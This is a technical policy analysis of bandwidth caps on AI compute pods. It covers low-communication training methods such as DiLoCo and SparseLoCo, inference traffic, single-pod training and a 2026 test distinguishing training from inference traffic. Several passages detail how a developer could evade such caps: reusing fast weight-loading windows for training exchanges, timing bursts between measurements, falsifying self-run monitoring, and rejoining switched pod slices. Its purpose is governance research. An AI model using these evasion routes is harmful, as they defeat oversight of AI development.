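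| H = 24, 4 bits per value | 96 | 1.4 GB/s | 14 MB/s |
| H = 100, 4 bits per value | 400 | 330 MB/s | 3.3 MB/s |
| H = 30, SparseLoCo (73-fold) | 2,200 | 59 MB/s | 0.59 MB/s |
| H = 20, 150-fold compression | 3,000 | 43 MB/s | 0.43 MB/s |
| Total reduction of 10,000 | 10,000 | 13 MB/s | 0.13 MB/s |

Rahman's model takes its default of 150-fold compression from Covenant-72B. Covenant-72B's figure is relative to 32-bit values, so compressing 16-bit gradients 150-fold would mean sending about half as many bits as SparseLoCo does. The last row matches the 1 Mb/s (0.125 MB/s) cap that Scher and Thiergart recommend.

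Sparse models need more bandwidth, and one shaped like DeepSeek-V3 needs about 18 times as much as Llama. Even so, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues calculated in a simulation that DeepSeek-V3 could train at close to full speed with links of 4 Gb/s (0.5 GB/s), while data parallelism would need 1 Tb/s. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained sparse models with up to 3.8 billion active weights, and these performed about as well as they did with ordinary training.

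The savings multiplied in the Streaming DiLoCo test, where H = 100 and fourfold compression together cut communication 400-fold without measurable loss of quality. That test had only two copies of the model. With many copies and heavy compression, downloading every other copy's update can take more data than downloading one full average. A SparseLoCo update for Llama is about 11 GB, so each of 128 pods would receive 1.4 TB per round if it downloaded the updates of all the others, compared with 810 GB for a full 16-bit average from a server.

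A server could add up the updates first, but the result would no longer be sparse. Each pod sends one entry in 64, so if the pods chose their entries independently, about 87% of the entries in the sum would be non-zero. The server would have to compress the result again before sending it back, perhaps with its own error feedback. Covenant-72B did not use such a server. If the server could compress the result only fourfold, the incoming traffic at H = 30 would be about 1.1 GB/s, not 59 MB/s. A regulator should probably assume that a developer could find a better solution, since none of the obstacles looks fundamental.

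A large H and heavy compression also multiply each other's delays. If each round sends one entry in 64, a typical entry waits about 64 rounds to be sent, which is about 1,900 steps with H = 30 and 6,400 with H = 100. By then, what the first of those rounds added to the remainder has shrunk to about 4% of its original size.

At a cap of 1 Mb/s, this effect would probably make the method unworkable. Sending one 11 GB update would take about 25 hours, during which each pod would complete about 14,000 training steps. The 67-day run would allow about 65 exchanges. Each exchange would include only one entry in 64, so the pods would share an update for a typical weight about once in the run. The developer would have to pause training for most exchanges, and with H = 100 the slowdown factor would be about 140, compared with 128 for training in a single pod, so connecting the pods would not help.

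The short periods of fast networking that Scher and Thiergart allow are a more serious weakness. At 400 Gb/s, a pod can exchange a complete, uncompressed set of outer gradients in under 20 seconds. One such period every 48 hours would give the 67-day run about 33 exchanges, with 28,000 steps between one and the next. No experiment has come close to that many steps between exchanges, but Douillard, Feng and colleagues tested a run with H = 1,000 in which the copies exchanged updates only 64 times, and the loss of quality was mild.

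If the developer used 16 pods for a year and a half, there would be about 270 fast periods and 3,500 steps between them. This might well work. To prevent it, inspectors would have to make sure that the fast setting only brings data into a pod, or that the pod clears its memory before each fast period.

### How far these runs are from the frontier

Each copy of the model still needs a pod with enough memory to hold its training state. Covenant-72B's training state is about 1.2 TB at 16 bytes per weight, and a participant's eight B200s have about 1.5 TB of memory. At the same 16 bytes per weight, a pod of 16 H100s could hold a model with up to 80 billion weights, and a pod of 128 could hold one with up to 640 billion. A larger model would also have to be split across pods in a pipeline.

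Training Covenant-72B took 4.8 × 10^23 operations. In 2026, Rahman called it the largest published run based on DiLoCo. Llama 3.1 405B took about 80 times as many in 2024, and GPT-5 took nearly 140 times as many, according to an estimate Rahman cites from the research group Epoch AI.

Decentralized runs have grown quickly, but from a very low level. INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10^22 operations, and Covenant-72B used eight times as many about 15 months later. That is roughly fivefold growth a year, only slightly faster than the fourfold growth that O'Gara and colleagues report for frontier training. Measured from the largest model in the 2023 DiLoCo experiments, the rate is about seventeenfold a year. The gap between decentralized and frontier runs would stay large for many years at the first rate but close within a few at the second. In 2025, Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI forecast the growth of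 decentralized runs more systematically, using data collected on past runs.

Frontier developers may adopt these methods for reasons unrelated to a cap. Rahman reports that Sevilla and Troynikov concluded in 2025 that a developer could get around the limits of local power grids by training a model across 23 large data centres, connected by 4,800 km of fibre and with a total power of 10 gigawatts. Google developed Decoupled DiLoCo mainly to cope with hardware failures. In its simulation of failures across 1.2 million chips, data-parallel training did useful work 58% of the time, compared with 88% for training with eight independent pods.

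## What running models for users needs from the network

A cap on each pod of 128 H100s has to be between about 14 MB/s and 0.13 MB/s to slow Llama-scale training a hundredfold, depending on how well the developer's low-communication training methods work. Such a cap is only useful if the pods can still serve users. Ordinary text traffic from a fully loaded modern pod needs 1 to 2 MB/s. AI agents that resend their whole history with every request can raise that to nearly 40 MB/s. One common way of dividing inference between machines sends as much data between them as training does.

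### Text in, text out

Inference has two phases. In prefill, the chips process all the tokens of the prompt in parallel. In decode, they generate the answer one token at a time. If one pod does both, only text has to cross its boundary, and

traffic = tokens per second per chip × chips in the pod × bytes per token

Scher and Thiergart based their estimate on Meta's figures for Llama 3.1 405B, which processed about 5,000 prompt tokens per second on 16 H100s. At that speed, 128 H100s would process 40,000. The model's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, so each token takes 17 bits, and the prompts come to 85 KB/s. Answers come to only about 17 KB/s because the model generates tokens more slowly than it processes prompts. Scher and Thiergart say compression could probably bring text below 1 bit per token, which looks optimistic for new text. A language model can compress text to roughly its prediction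 error, and the 2.25-nat error in the Streaming DiLoCo tests corresponds to about 3.2 bits per token.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin arrive at a much higher figure, about 1.4 MB/s for a rack of 72 GPUs. They assume that each GPU handles 10,000 tokens per second when serving DeepSeek-R1, at 2 bytes per token. That is 32 times as many tokens per chip as in the older estimate. The model accounts for a factor of about 11, since R1 uses 37 billion weights per token and Llama uses 405 billion. Newer chips, lower precision and better software probably account for the rest.

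Recent measurements support the figure of 10,000 tokens per second per GPU. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* reports tests from May 2026 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights, 49 billion of them active. With prompts of 8,192 tokens and answers of 1,024, throughput peaked at 8,933 tokens per second per GPU on GB200s and 11,056 on GB300s, counting both input and output. At the GB300 peak, a rack would exchange 1.6 MB/s, of which 1.4 MB/s is incoming, but each user got only about 13 tokens per second. When each user got 50, throughput fell to 941 tokens per second per GPU, and the rack would need about 0.14 MB/s.

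Scher and Thiergart's estimate of 85 KB/s is too low even for H100s. In the SGLang Team's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism on 96 H100 GPUs* (2025), a server of eight H100s processed 52,300 input tokens per second. If all 128 H100s in a pod did prefill at that rate, they would take in 1.8 MB/s. That is 21 times the estimate and 14 times the 125 KB/s cap that Scher and Thiergart recommended partly because of it.

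Lucid Computing estimates that a rack of 72 GB200s running a larger model, with 6 trillion weights and 400 billion active, can process up to 450,000 prompt tokens per second. At 4 bytes of raw text per token, this requires 1.8 MB/s, or 5 to 6 MB/s with a generous allowance for encryption, web protocols and retries. The token rate is probably about double what it should be, because Lucid Computing describes the rack as running at half its peak speed but uses 360 quadrillion operations per second, which is the full 8-bit peak according to SemiAnalysis' specifications. A cap based on this overestimate would still leave enough room for inference.

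Even a large service has little text traffic. According to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025), DeepSeek's service took in 608 billion tokens and generated 168 billion in 24 hours. At 17 bits per token, the whole service averaged about 15 MB/s in and 4 MB/s out, so one 1 Gb/s cable could have carried eight times the incoming text.

### Agents that resend their history

These estimates assume that the chips must process every token that enters the pod, which is not true of AI agents. Agents work through a long task by calling tools such as a web search or a code interpreter. After each call, the agent's software adds the result to the history and sends the whole history back to the model. vLLM (2026), the team behind a widely used serving program, describes a benchmark built from real coding sessions. The median session had 43 turns, and the median request had 142,000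 tokens of input and 444 of output.

Recomputing the history at every turn would waste a lot of computation, so the chips keep a KV cache, which stores the intermediate values that the attention layers need for each earlier token. In the benchmark, more than 96% of the input tokens could come from this cache. A pod can therefore accept far more text than it could process from scratch. vLLM's fastest configuration handled 130,000 tokens per second per GPU, including cached tokens. At that rate, a rack of 72 GPUs would receive 19 to 37 MB/s at 2 to 4 bytes per token, if the full history crosses the boundary at every turn.

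| Basis of the estimate | Chips in the pod | Tokens per second per chip | Bytes per token | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart, Llama 3.1 405B | 128 H100s | 313 | 2.1 | 85 KB/s |
| SGLang Team, DeepSeek, prefill only | 128 H100s | 6,540 | 2.1 | 1.8 MB/s |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin, DeepSeek-R1 | 72 | 10,000 | 2 | 1.4 MB/s |
| SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72 GB300s | 11,056 | 2 | 1.6 MB/s |
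| Lucid Computing, 6 trillion weights, raw text | 72 GB200s | 6,250 | 4 | 1.8 MB/s |
| Lucid Computing, mostly images | 72 GB200s | 6,250 | 50–150 | 30–60 MB/s |
| vLLM, agents resending full history | 72 | 130,000 | 2–4 | 19–37 MB/s |

A cap of 1 Mb/s would badly slow this kind of work. A single 142,000-token request would take about 2.4 seconds to enter the pod, and no other request could enter during that time.

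Operators could avoid most of the traffic by keeping the history in the pod and sending only the new text. If 4% of the tokens are new, this cuts the traffic from 19–37 MB/s to about 0.8–1.5 MB/s. Each request then has to reach the pod that holds its history, but operators have a reason to arrange this anyway. In vLLM's tests, several ways of spreading requests evenly over the GPUs all performed worse than keeping each session where it started.

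Lucid Computing's proposal forbids this by requiring a router that sends every request to a random pod, so that pods cannot use requests to pass training data to one another. With 100 pods behind a router, a request has a 1% chance of returning to the pod that holds its history. Any other pod has to process the history from scratch, which for the agents in the benchmark means up to 25 times as much prefill.

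*AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a small version of the problem, in which a model ran on GB200s with its KV cache divided into four separate parts. Many requests landed on a GPU that did not hold their history, and only 28.8% of input tokens came from the cache, when 96% could have. In a similar test with slightly more sessions, throughput was 40% lower than with an undivided cache. Lucid Computing acknowledges that random routing is likely to affect performance and needs more research. It treats a re-sent history as ordinary prefill, which gives the right traffic for its design but doesn't show how many extra chips the design would need. Assigning each session to a random pod and keeping it there would avoid the waste, but would also give a would-be violator a stable connection to a particular pod.

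### KV-cache transfers between pods

Many operators run prefill and decode on different machines, because prefill needs computing speed and decode needs fast memory. The prefill machine then has to send the decode machine the KV cache for the whole prompt. *OasisKV* (2026) notes that in a conventional handover, this traffic grows in proportion to prompt length.

The KV cache is far larger than the text, which takes only 2 to 4 bytes per token. Zhao and colleagues give the cache's size as 516 KB per token for Llama 3.1 405B and 70 KB for DeepSeek-V3, which stores a compressed version. For a request of 142,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V3's cache would be about 10 GB and would take 80 seconds to move to another pod at 1 Gb/s, or 22 hours at 1 Mb/s.

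*Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), by researchers at the Chinese developer Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, measures how fast prefill produces this data. The required data rate is the cache size divided by the prefill time. For prompts of about 32,000 tokens on eight H200s, the rate was 60 Gb/s for MiniMax-M2.5, which uses ordinary attention in every layer. It was 2.6 Gb/s for Ring-2.5-1T, which replaces most of its attention layers with layers whose stored data does not grow with the prompt.

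A pod of 128 H200s doing only prefill would therefore send 120 GB/s with the first model and 5 GB/s with the second. The higher figure is close to the 130 GB/s at which a cap starts to slow the training of Llama 3.1 405B, and the lower is 40 times what a 1 Gb/s link can carry. So a boundary cap that restricts training also forces operators to keep prefill and decode for each request in the same pod.

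This is probably a small sacrifice for most operators. *Prefill-as-a-Service* proposes running prefill in one data centre and decode in another, but only for requests with more than 19,400 new tokens. In its case study, 32 H200s would send an average of 13 Gb/s (1.6 GB/s) to a second cluster. A cap would rule out the resulting throughput gain, calculated from measured speeds to be about 15% over ordinary serving at the same cost.

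Sharing cached histories between pods would also be impractical. For Moonshot's test model, the cache for 128,000 tokens is about 2.4 GB, which takes 19 seconds to send at 1 Gb/s. Eight H200s can recompute it in 7.4 seconds.

### Images, video and tools

Images use more bytes per token than text, roughly 50 to 150 by Lucid Computing's estimate. It calculates that a hypothetical rack busy with image-heavy requests would take in 30 to 60 MB/s, which would use about a quarter to a half of the 1 Gb/s that Lucid Computing would allow. It estimates that outgoing traffic would reach about 10 MB/s if the pod returned embeddings, the lists of numbers that search systems use to compare texts.

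Generated images and video also have to leave the pod. A five-second video of 81 frames at 480 × 832 pixels is 97 MB uncompressed, so the pod has to compress it before sending. Scher and Thiergart were unsure how to handle such outputs but suggested, among other things, restricting many pods to text and inspecting the others more closely.

Tool use creates another problem. If a model can browse the web or run code inside a pod, the pod needs connections that could also carry training data. Lucid Computing would therefore make each pod a "pure inference appliance". The model writes a short request for a tool, software outside the pod runs the tool, and the result returns as a new prompt. The requests add almost nothing to the traffic, but the history must be sent again with each result unless the pod has stored it. Lucid Computing expects this to cause little trouble for standard services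 such as text generation. Work that needs interactive debugging, direct database access or code running next to the model would have to move elsewhere.

### Loading the model

Before a pod can serve anyone, it has to load the model. The time this takes depends on the size of the weights and the speed of the link:

| Model | 1 Mb/s | 1 MB/s | 1 Gb/s | 400 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits (810 GB) | 75 days | 9 days | 1.8 hours | 16 seconds |
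| 6 trillion weights at 8 bits (6 TB) | 1.5 years | 69 days | 13 hours | 2 minutes |

At 1 Gb/s, operators could tolerate the delay, though a pod that lost its weights in a power cut could be out of service for half a day. At 1 Mb/s or 1 MB/s, they would need an exception to the cap. Scher and Thiergart propose the scheduled fast period for this, but a developer could also use it to exchange training updates, as the DiLoCo calculation showed.

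Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that a regulator could instead limit the average traffic over a longer time, or permit rare bursts. A stricter option is to load the weights onto a server that the inspectors trust, check that they belong to a permitted model, and only then send them to the pod. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also point out that loading a model moves data in only one direction. A fast period for incoming data alone would therefore be enough, and inspectors would not need to examine the weights.

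Keeping a copy of the weights on disks inside the pod would also avoid most reloading. But the same disks could hold training state, so Lucid Computing wants to limit them. Its example pod has 4 TB of fast storage, which is too little to hold its own 6 TB model.

### What serving needs inside a pod

Quilici and colleagues report that Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion weights, does not fit on a server of eight B200s. vLLM ran it on 16 GB300s. Operators often use more chips than the weights require because adding chips makes each one more productive.

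DeepSeek's published set-up for V3 and R1, for example, uses separate groups of H800s for prefill and decode. A prefill group has 32 GPUs in four servers, and each GPU holds nine of a layer's routed experts. A decode group has 144 GPUs in 18 servers, and each GPU holds two. Every GPU also holds the shared expert, which processes all tokens. Each group's routed experts include 32 duplicates, which help spread the load.

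Decode groups are larger because a GPU generating text spends much of its time reading weights from memory. Once the GPU has read an expert's weights, it can apply them to every token waiting for that expert, so collecting tokens from many users lets each read serve more tokens. Each GPU also holds only two experts, which leaves it less to read and more memory for the KV cache.

The price is heavy traffic within the group, since every expert layer requires an all-to-all exchange. Zhao and colleagues calculated the resulting speed limit for GPUs that each process 32 tokens at a time. A token goes to eight routed experts and one shared expert, with about 7,000 values sent at 1 byte each and returned at 2 bytes. One exchange takes

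(1 + 2) × 32 × 9 × 7,000 bytes / 50 GB/s = 121 microseconds

over a 400 Gb/s adapter. As in training, DeepSeek alternates between two batches to overlap computing and communication, so each layer takes at least twice that time. Over 61 layers, this comes to 14.76 milliseconds per output token, or at most 67 tokens per second for each user. With the 900 GB/s links of a GB200 rack, the theoretical limit would be about 1,200.

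SemiAnalysis describes the same effect. In groups of 8 to 16 GPUs connected at 900 GB/s, the exchanges can happen while the chips compute. At 50 GB/s, they take 18 times as long and delay the computation.

A boundary cap does not limit these links, and a pod of 128 H100s or one modern rack is large enough to serve these models efficiently. The SGLang Team ran both prefill and decode for DeepSeek's model on 96 H100s. The highest throughput that SemiAnalysis measured on GB300s came from 24 GPUs for prefill and 8 for decode. DeepSeek's own deployment uses larger groups, and even one of its decode groups would not fit in a pod of 128 GPUs.

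### Why a low per-chip cap harms serving

A per-chip cap slows the links that serving depends on. Processing a prompt, called prefill, takes a third as much computing per token as training because there is no backward pass, but tensor parallelism needs half as much communication. Prefill therefore needs 1.5 times as much bandwidth as training at the same computing speed. For eight H100s sharing each layer of Llama 3.1 405B, the earlier formula gives 38 GB/s per chip for training and 57 GB/s for prefill.

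Under a cap of 1 Gb/s per chip, those eight H100s would need about 16 minutes to exchange the data for a prompt of 8,192 tokens, compared with 2 seconds for the computation. Under the same cap, DeepSeek's decode method would take 5.9 seconds per output token by the formula of Zhao and colleagues, so a 700-token answer would take more than an hour.

Serving would suffer well before a cap was low enough to slow training a hundredfold. DeepSeek's users received 20 to 22 tokens per second, or one about every 48 milliseconds. At roughly 15 GB/s per chip, the exchanges between chips alone would take that long. The earlier estimate was that a cap would begin to slow DeepSeek-V3's training run at 50 to 100 GB/s in each direction. To slow that run a hundredfold, even if DeepSeek changed nothing about it, the cap would have to be 0.5 to 1 GB/s. At that cap, each output token would take 0.7 to 1.5 seconds.

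Operators could adapt to a bandwidth cap, as developers can in training. If they run Llama as a pipeline, only 33 KB per token passes from one chip to the next, so a 1 Gb/s link can carry 3,800 tokens per second. That is three-quarters of the prefill rate Meta achieved on 16 H100s.

But a pipeline makes each user wait longer. For every output token, the chips must read their shares of the weights one after the other instead of all at once. On GB200s, whose memory delivers 8 TB/s, reading Llama's 810 GB this way takes 0.1 seconds, which limits each user to 10 tokens per second. Eight chips that share every layer could give each user up to 80 tokens per second. Pipelines also suit agents poorly. The vLLM project found that they work well for long new prompts, but that most agent requests contain too little new text to keep all the stages busy.

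So a per-chip cap of 1 Gb/s would slow training about 19-fold but still allow slow serving. A boundary cap can slow training far more without changing how fast a pod generates text.

### The July 2026 hardware test

Sarbakysh and Moskvin have published the most direct test so far of whether training can be distinguished from inference by its network traffic. They rented two Microsoft Azure servers, each with two A100s, connected by a 100 Gb/s Ethernet link. The A100s in each server had no NVLink and exchanged data at about 32 GB/s, roughly 20 times slower than in a typical training cluster. Software on each server recorded the traffic every 15 seconds, and the analysis mostly used five-minute averages.

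For training, they used both servers to fine-tune the dense model Llama 3.1 8B for 400 steps and a small mixture-of-experts model from the Mixtral family. For inference, Llama 2 70B answered text prompts, Stable Diffusion XL generated 1,024 × 1,024-pixel images, and a version of Wan2.2 generated five-second videos. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B with DiLoCo to imitate a developer trying to evade the limit.

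| Workload | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, dense and sparse | 2–3 GB/s on average |
| DiLoCo, exchanging every 500 steps | bursts of 0.15–0.2 GB/s, otherwise none |
| Image generation | peaks of about 700 KB/s |
| Video generation | below 1 MB/s, with long pauses |
| Text generation | about 10 KB/s |

(The lower training figure of 1 GB/s mentioned earlier comes from one of their charts.)

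DiLoCo cut the training run's total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but its bursts were still clearly distinguishable from inference traffic. An alarm set at 1 MB/s would catch them. Sarbakysh and Moskvin conclude that 1 MB/s would also work as a hard limit, because training could not finish in a reasonable time. They do not describe a run under that limit.

The paper's figures suggest that a 1 MB/s limit would slow the DiLoCo run by a factor of about 20. At that speed, its 100 GB would take about 28 hours to send, while the ordinary run, which sent 10 TB at 2 GB/s, must have taken about an hour and a half. Sending 4 bits per value instead of 16 would reduce the factor to about 5. This is a small fine-tuning job, so the factors don't carry over to frontier training, but the test does not show that a 1 MB/s limit defeats DiLoCo.

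The inference results are also hard to apply to real services. The text workload was light, with one request every two seconds and answers of about 500 words. According to the description of the set-up, Llama 2 70B ran on a single server, so the test did not measure traffic between servers when a model is split across them. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a busy rack of 72 GPUs needs 1.4 MB/s for text, which is more than the proposed limit. At that rate, the rack would send about 5 GB an hour and set off their second alarm, which triggers at 2 GB.

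Image generation would exceed the limit by more. The test produced one image every two seconds. Even if this took all four A100s, 72 A100s would produce 18 times as much, with peaks of nearly 13 MB/s, and current chips are several times faster. Sarbakysh and Moskvin recommend adapting the limit to the workload, with a default of 1 to 10 Mb/s and a higher limit for operators who can show they need it.

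Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that their prototype's security is weak. The operator being inspected runs the monitoring software on its own machines and could easily falsify the results. The software monitors only the main network adapter and the connections inside each server, so it would miss traffic on any other link. An operator could also time short bursts to fall between measurements. The hourly alarm would still catch large transfers, and a hard limit would not depend on the measurements. A limit enforced in hardware would be more trustworthy, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that another group, Amodo, built a prototype in 2026 that uses programmable network adapters to restrict traffic.

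## Training that a cap leaves possible

A boundary cap does not slow training that stays inside one pod. If the pod is a rack of 72 NVIDIA GB200s, it can do about 2 × 10^24 operations a year. At that rate, it could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run in about 17 months. Universities and small companies can therefore keep training and fine-tuning models under a cap, but so can a developer the cap is meant to restrain. Reinforcement learning can spread over several pods, because most of its computing goes into generating text.

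### One pod for one year

SemiAnalysis lists a peak of 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second for each GB200, or 180 quadrillion for the rack. (NVIDIA lists 360 quadrillion, but that figure counts a feature for skipping zeros that ordinary training doesn't use. Rahman uses 162.) If training achieves 40% of the peak, about the same as Meta's Llama run, one year gives

0.4 × 1.8 × 10^17 × 3.16 × 10^7 seconds = 2.3 × 10^24 operations

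Training DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 operations, according to Rahman. Its training state of about 9 TB fits in the rack's 13.4 TB of GPU memory.

The next table repeats the calculation for newer and larger systems. NVIDIA gives the Vera Rubin rack's peak as 288 quadrillion operations per second at 16 bits and 1,260 quadrillion at 8 bits. Google connects thousands of its own AI chips, called TPUs, in a fast network called a pod. Rahman lists a pod of the older TPU v5p at 4,113 quadrillion, and Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists the current Ironwood pod at 42,500 quadrillion. The figures for Ironwood's successor, the TPU 8t, in Gupta and Mugazambi's *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (2026) imply about 60,000 quadrillion at 8 bits. Huawei's Atlas 950 reaches 8,000 quadrillion, according to TechRadar's *Huawei debuts its Atlas 950 AI SuperPoD at MWC 2026* (2026).

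For 8-bit figures, the table assumes that training achieves 20% of the peak, which is roughly what DeepSeek managed on its H800s.

| System treated as one pod | Chips | Operations per year | Time for a run like DeepSeek-V3's | Time for a run like Llama 3.1 405B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 rack | 72 | 2.3 × 10^24 | 17 months | 17 years |
| Vera Rubin rack, 16-bit | 72 | 3.6 × 10^24 | 11 months | 10 years |
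| Vera Rubin rack, 8-bit | 72 | 8.0 × 10^24 | 5 months | 5 years |
| Huawei Atlas 950 | 8,192 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 24 days | 9 months |
| Google TPU v5p pod | 8,960 | 5.2 × 10^25 | 23 days | 9 months |
| Google Ironwood pod | 9,216 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 5 days | 7 weeks |
| Google TPU 8t superpod | 9,600 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 3 days | 5 weeks |

Even the smallest of these systems could break some proposed limits on its own. Rahman describes a 2025 treaty proposal by Scher and colleagues that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and fine-tuning above 10^23. One GB200 rack would pass the training limit in just over five months and the fine-tuning limit in 16 days. The proposal would also require registration of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. A group of 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations.

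### Larger pods weaken every cap

The slowdown factor can't exceed the number of pods in a run, so larger pods lower its maximum. A cluster of 100,000 H100s has the computing power of about 550 GB200 racks, so a cap around each rack could slow a run of that size by a factor of at most about 550. The maximum is 24 with TPU v5p pods and about 3 with TPU 8t superpods. If a regulator counted each superpod as one pod, even cutting every link between superpods would only about triple the training time.

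Manufacturers are making these groups larger for commercial reasons. The Decoder's *GTC 2026* (2026) reports that Nvidia has announced systems whose fast links will join 144, 576 and 1,152 GPUs, up from 72 today. Each GPU in the 576-GPU system will have 1 TB of memory, so the system could hold the training state of the 60-trillion-weight model in Lucid Computing's analysis (480 TB at 8 bytes per weight). That training state would fill 36 of today's racks.

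Systems designed for inference are also growing. Google's TPU 8i, which Gupta and Mugazambi describe as a chip for serving and reasoning, comes in pods with up to 1,024 active chips. If its 8-bit speed is half its 4-bit speed, as on the TPU 8t, a full pod could complete a run like Llama's in about 14 months. A rule that allows "one inference system" per pod could therefore permit a lot of training.

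Operators can divide some of the large systems without recabling them. ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes how optical switches can split a TPU 8t superpod into slices of any size or shape. A regulator could use the same method to create small pods, but would have to control the switches, because an operator could rejoin the slices just as easily.

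A limit of one rack per pod loosens over time, just as a limit on the number of chips does. According to the table, a Vera Rubin rack can do 1.6 to 3.5 times as much training per year as a GB200 rack, depending on the number format. Rahman recommends thresholds for both computing power and memory. Both matter, as hardware just below the 16-H100 limit shows. A group of 50 A100s and a group of 17 TPU v6e chips each have the computing power of about 15.8 H100s, but the A100s have 4 TB of memory and the TPUs have 0.54 TB.

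### Memory for training and for serving

Serving a model takes 1 byte per weight at 8-bit precision, plus room for the KV cache. A conventional training state takes 16 bytes per weight: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for the optimizer, which keeps a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages. Compact number formats can halve that total. Lucid Computing estimates that training typically needs 6 to 10 times as much GPU memory as inference.

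A GB200 rack can therefore serve a model with 6 trillion weights and have about 7 TB left for the KV cache, but it can train a model with at most 0.8 trillion weights at 16 bytes per weight, or 1.7 trillion at 8. The training state of the 6-trillion-weight model would take 48 to 96 TB. If a regulator makes pods just large enough to serve the best current model, no single pod can hold that model's training state in GPU memory.

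A Vera Rubin rack has up to 54 TB of main memory in addition to its 20.7 TB of GPU memory, so the two together could hold the 48 TB version. But training it in one rack would still take too long. If the model uses 400 billion weights per token and trains on 40 trillion tokens, as in Lucid Computing's example, the run needs almost 10^26 operations, which would take about 12 years.

For dense models, training time usually limits model size before memory does. A common rule of thumb is that a developer should train on about 20 tokens per weight. At that ratio, a GB200 rack could train a dense model with about 140 billion weights in a year. The training state would take 2.2 TB, a sixth of the rack's GPU memory. A memory limit strict enough to prevent this run would also prevent the rack from serving large models. The memory barrier mostly affects sparse models, which have many weights relative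 to the computing they need.

### Fine-tuning and research

Most academic and commercial training is small enough for one pod. On a GB200 rack at 40% of its peak:

- training a model with 1 billion weights on 20 billion tokens takes 28 minutes
- training a model with 8 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens takes 8 days
- fine-tuning all the weights of Llama 3.1 405B on 1 billion tokens takes 9 hours

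Many users need even less, because they fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a correction to each matrix as the product of two thin matrices. A 16,384 × 16,384 matrix has 268 million weights. If the thin matrices are 16 numbers wide, they have about 524,000 in total, or 0.2% as many. For all of Llama 3.1 405B, the training state of the corrections would be about 13 GB, on top of 810 GB for the original weights at 16 bits. A pod that can serve a model usually has enough memory to fine-tune it this way. The finished corrections are about 1.6 GB, so sending them to another pod takes 13 seconds at 1 Gb/s or 3.6 hours at 1 Mb/s.

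A very low cap can slow even single-pod training, because it limits how fast the training text can enter the pod. DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens come to about 30 TB at 2 bytes each. One GB200 rack would read them at about 0.65 MB/s, five times what a 1 Mb/s link can carry. Compression would close much of that gap, and so would loading the text onto disks before the cap takes effect. Lucid Computing's limit of 4 TB of fast storage per pod would make preloading harder. The same restrictions would burden legitimate users. The trillion tokens for the 8-billion-weight model would take about six months to load at 1 Mb/s, compared with four and a half hours at 1 Gb/s.

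The regulator's other rules also affect how much small-scale work remains possible. Under Lucid Computing's inference-only rule, people who fine-tune models or run custom research code would need separate machines. But the traffic limit alone would not reveal secret training inside a pod. Lucid Computing says its estimates do not cover training, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning inside one pod, and leaves these to a later phase in which inspectors would check the pods' work by recomputing it.

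A large developer with 1,000 pods can also run 1,000 separate experiments at full speed, and developers use such experiments to find more efficient training methods. Rahman cites an estimate that better methods currently reduce the computing needed for a given result about threefold a year. After about three more years at that rate, a GB200 rack could match GPT-5's estimated training run of 6.6 × 10^25 operations in one year of computing. If efficiency instead improved by 50% a year, the rate Rahman assumes under a strict treaty, reaching that point would take about eight years. Both figures assume that methods developed in small experiments also work in larger runs, which developers could no longer easily test.

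Combining many separately trained, pod-sized models into one strong model would get around the single-pod limit more directly. Lucid Computing lists this as a risk to watch, but says no published method yet matches the quality of training one large model.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) usually follows the main training run. The model makes many attempts at a task, such as a programming problem, and software scores each one. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is ordinary inference, so the chips doing it don't exchange gradients with one another. They need each new version of the weights and send back text.

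*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model of 32 billion weights this way over the internet. A central cluster updated the weights, and outside contributors generated the attempts on their own GPUs. Each round used 4,096 attempts, 16 for each of 256 problems. Generating the attempts took 82% of the total operations, 4.5 times as many as training on them.

Sending 62 GB of new weights to the contributors took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 Mb/s. The central cluster spent about 22 minutes training in each round, so the transfer could happen in the background. The contributors sent back far less data. Target lengths for their attempts in the main run ranged from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens. At an average of 6,000 tokens, the text of one round is about 50 MB, less than a thousandth of the size of the weights.

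Because the transfer takes time, the contributors always worked with slightly outdated weights. The team allowed a delay of two rounds. In an earlier test on a model with 1.5 billion weights, delays of up to four rounds did not noticeably reduce the model's scores during training. The test was small, and the team had trouble keeping larger models stable for other reasons, so a frontier model might tolerate less delay.

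In *INTELLECT-3*, Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) used a similar system for a sparse model with 106 billion weights on up to 512 H200s, which have about the computing power of three GB200 racks. When new weights arrive, their software pauses generation, loads the weights and continues the same attempts. It discards any attempt that spans too many versions of the weights. The inference servers run independently, and output grew in proportion to their number. A boundary cap would interfere with that arrangement only in the delivery of new weights.

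### How long new weights take to arrive

DeepSeek-V3's weights take up 671 GB at 8 bits each. The table shows how long one new version would take to enter a pod. The last column assumes that a method called *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reduces the data about 100-fold.

| Cap per pod | All the weights | Changed weights only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Mb/s | 62 days | 15 hours |
| 1 MB/s | 8 days | 1.9 hours |
| 1 Gb/s | 1.5 hours | 54 seconds |

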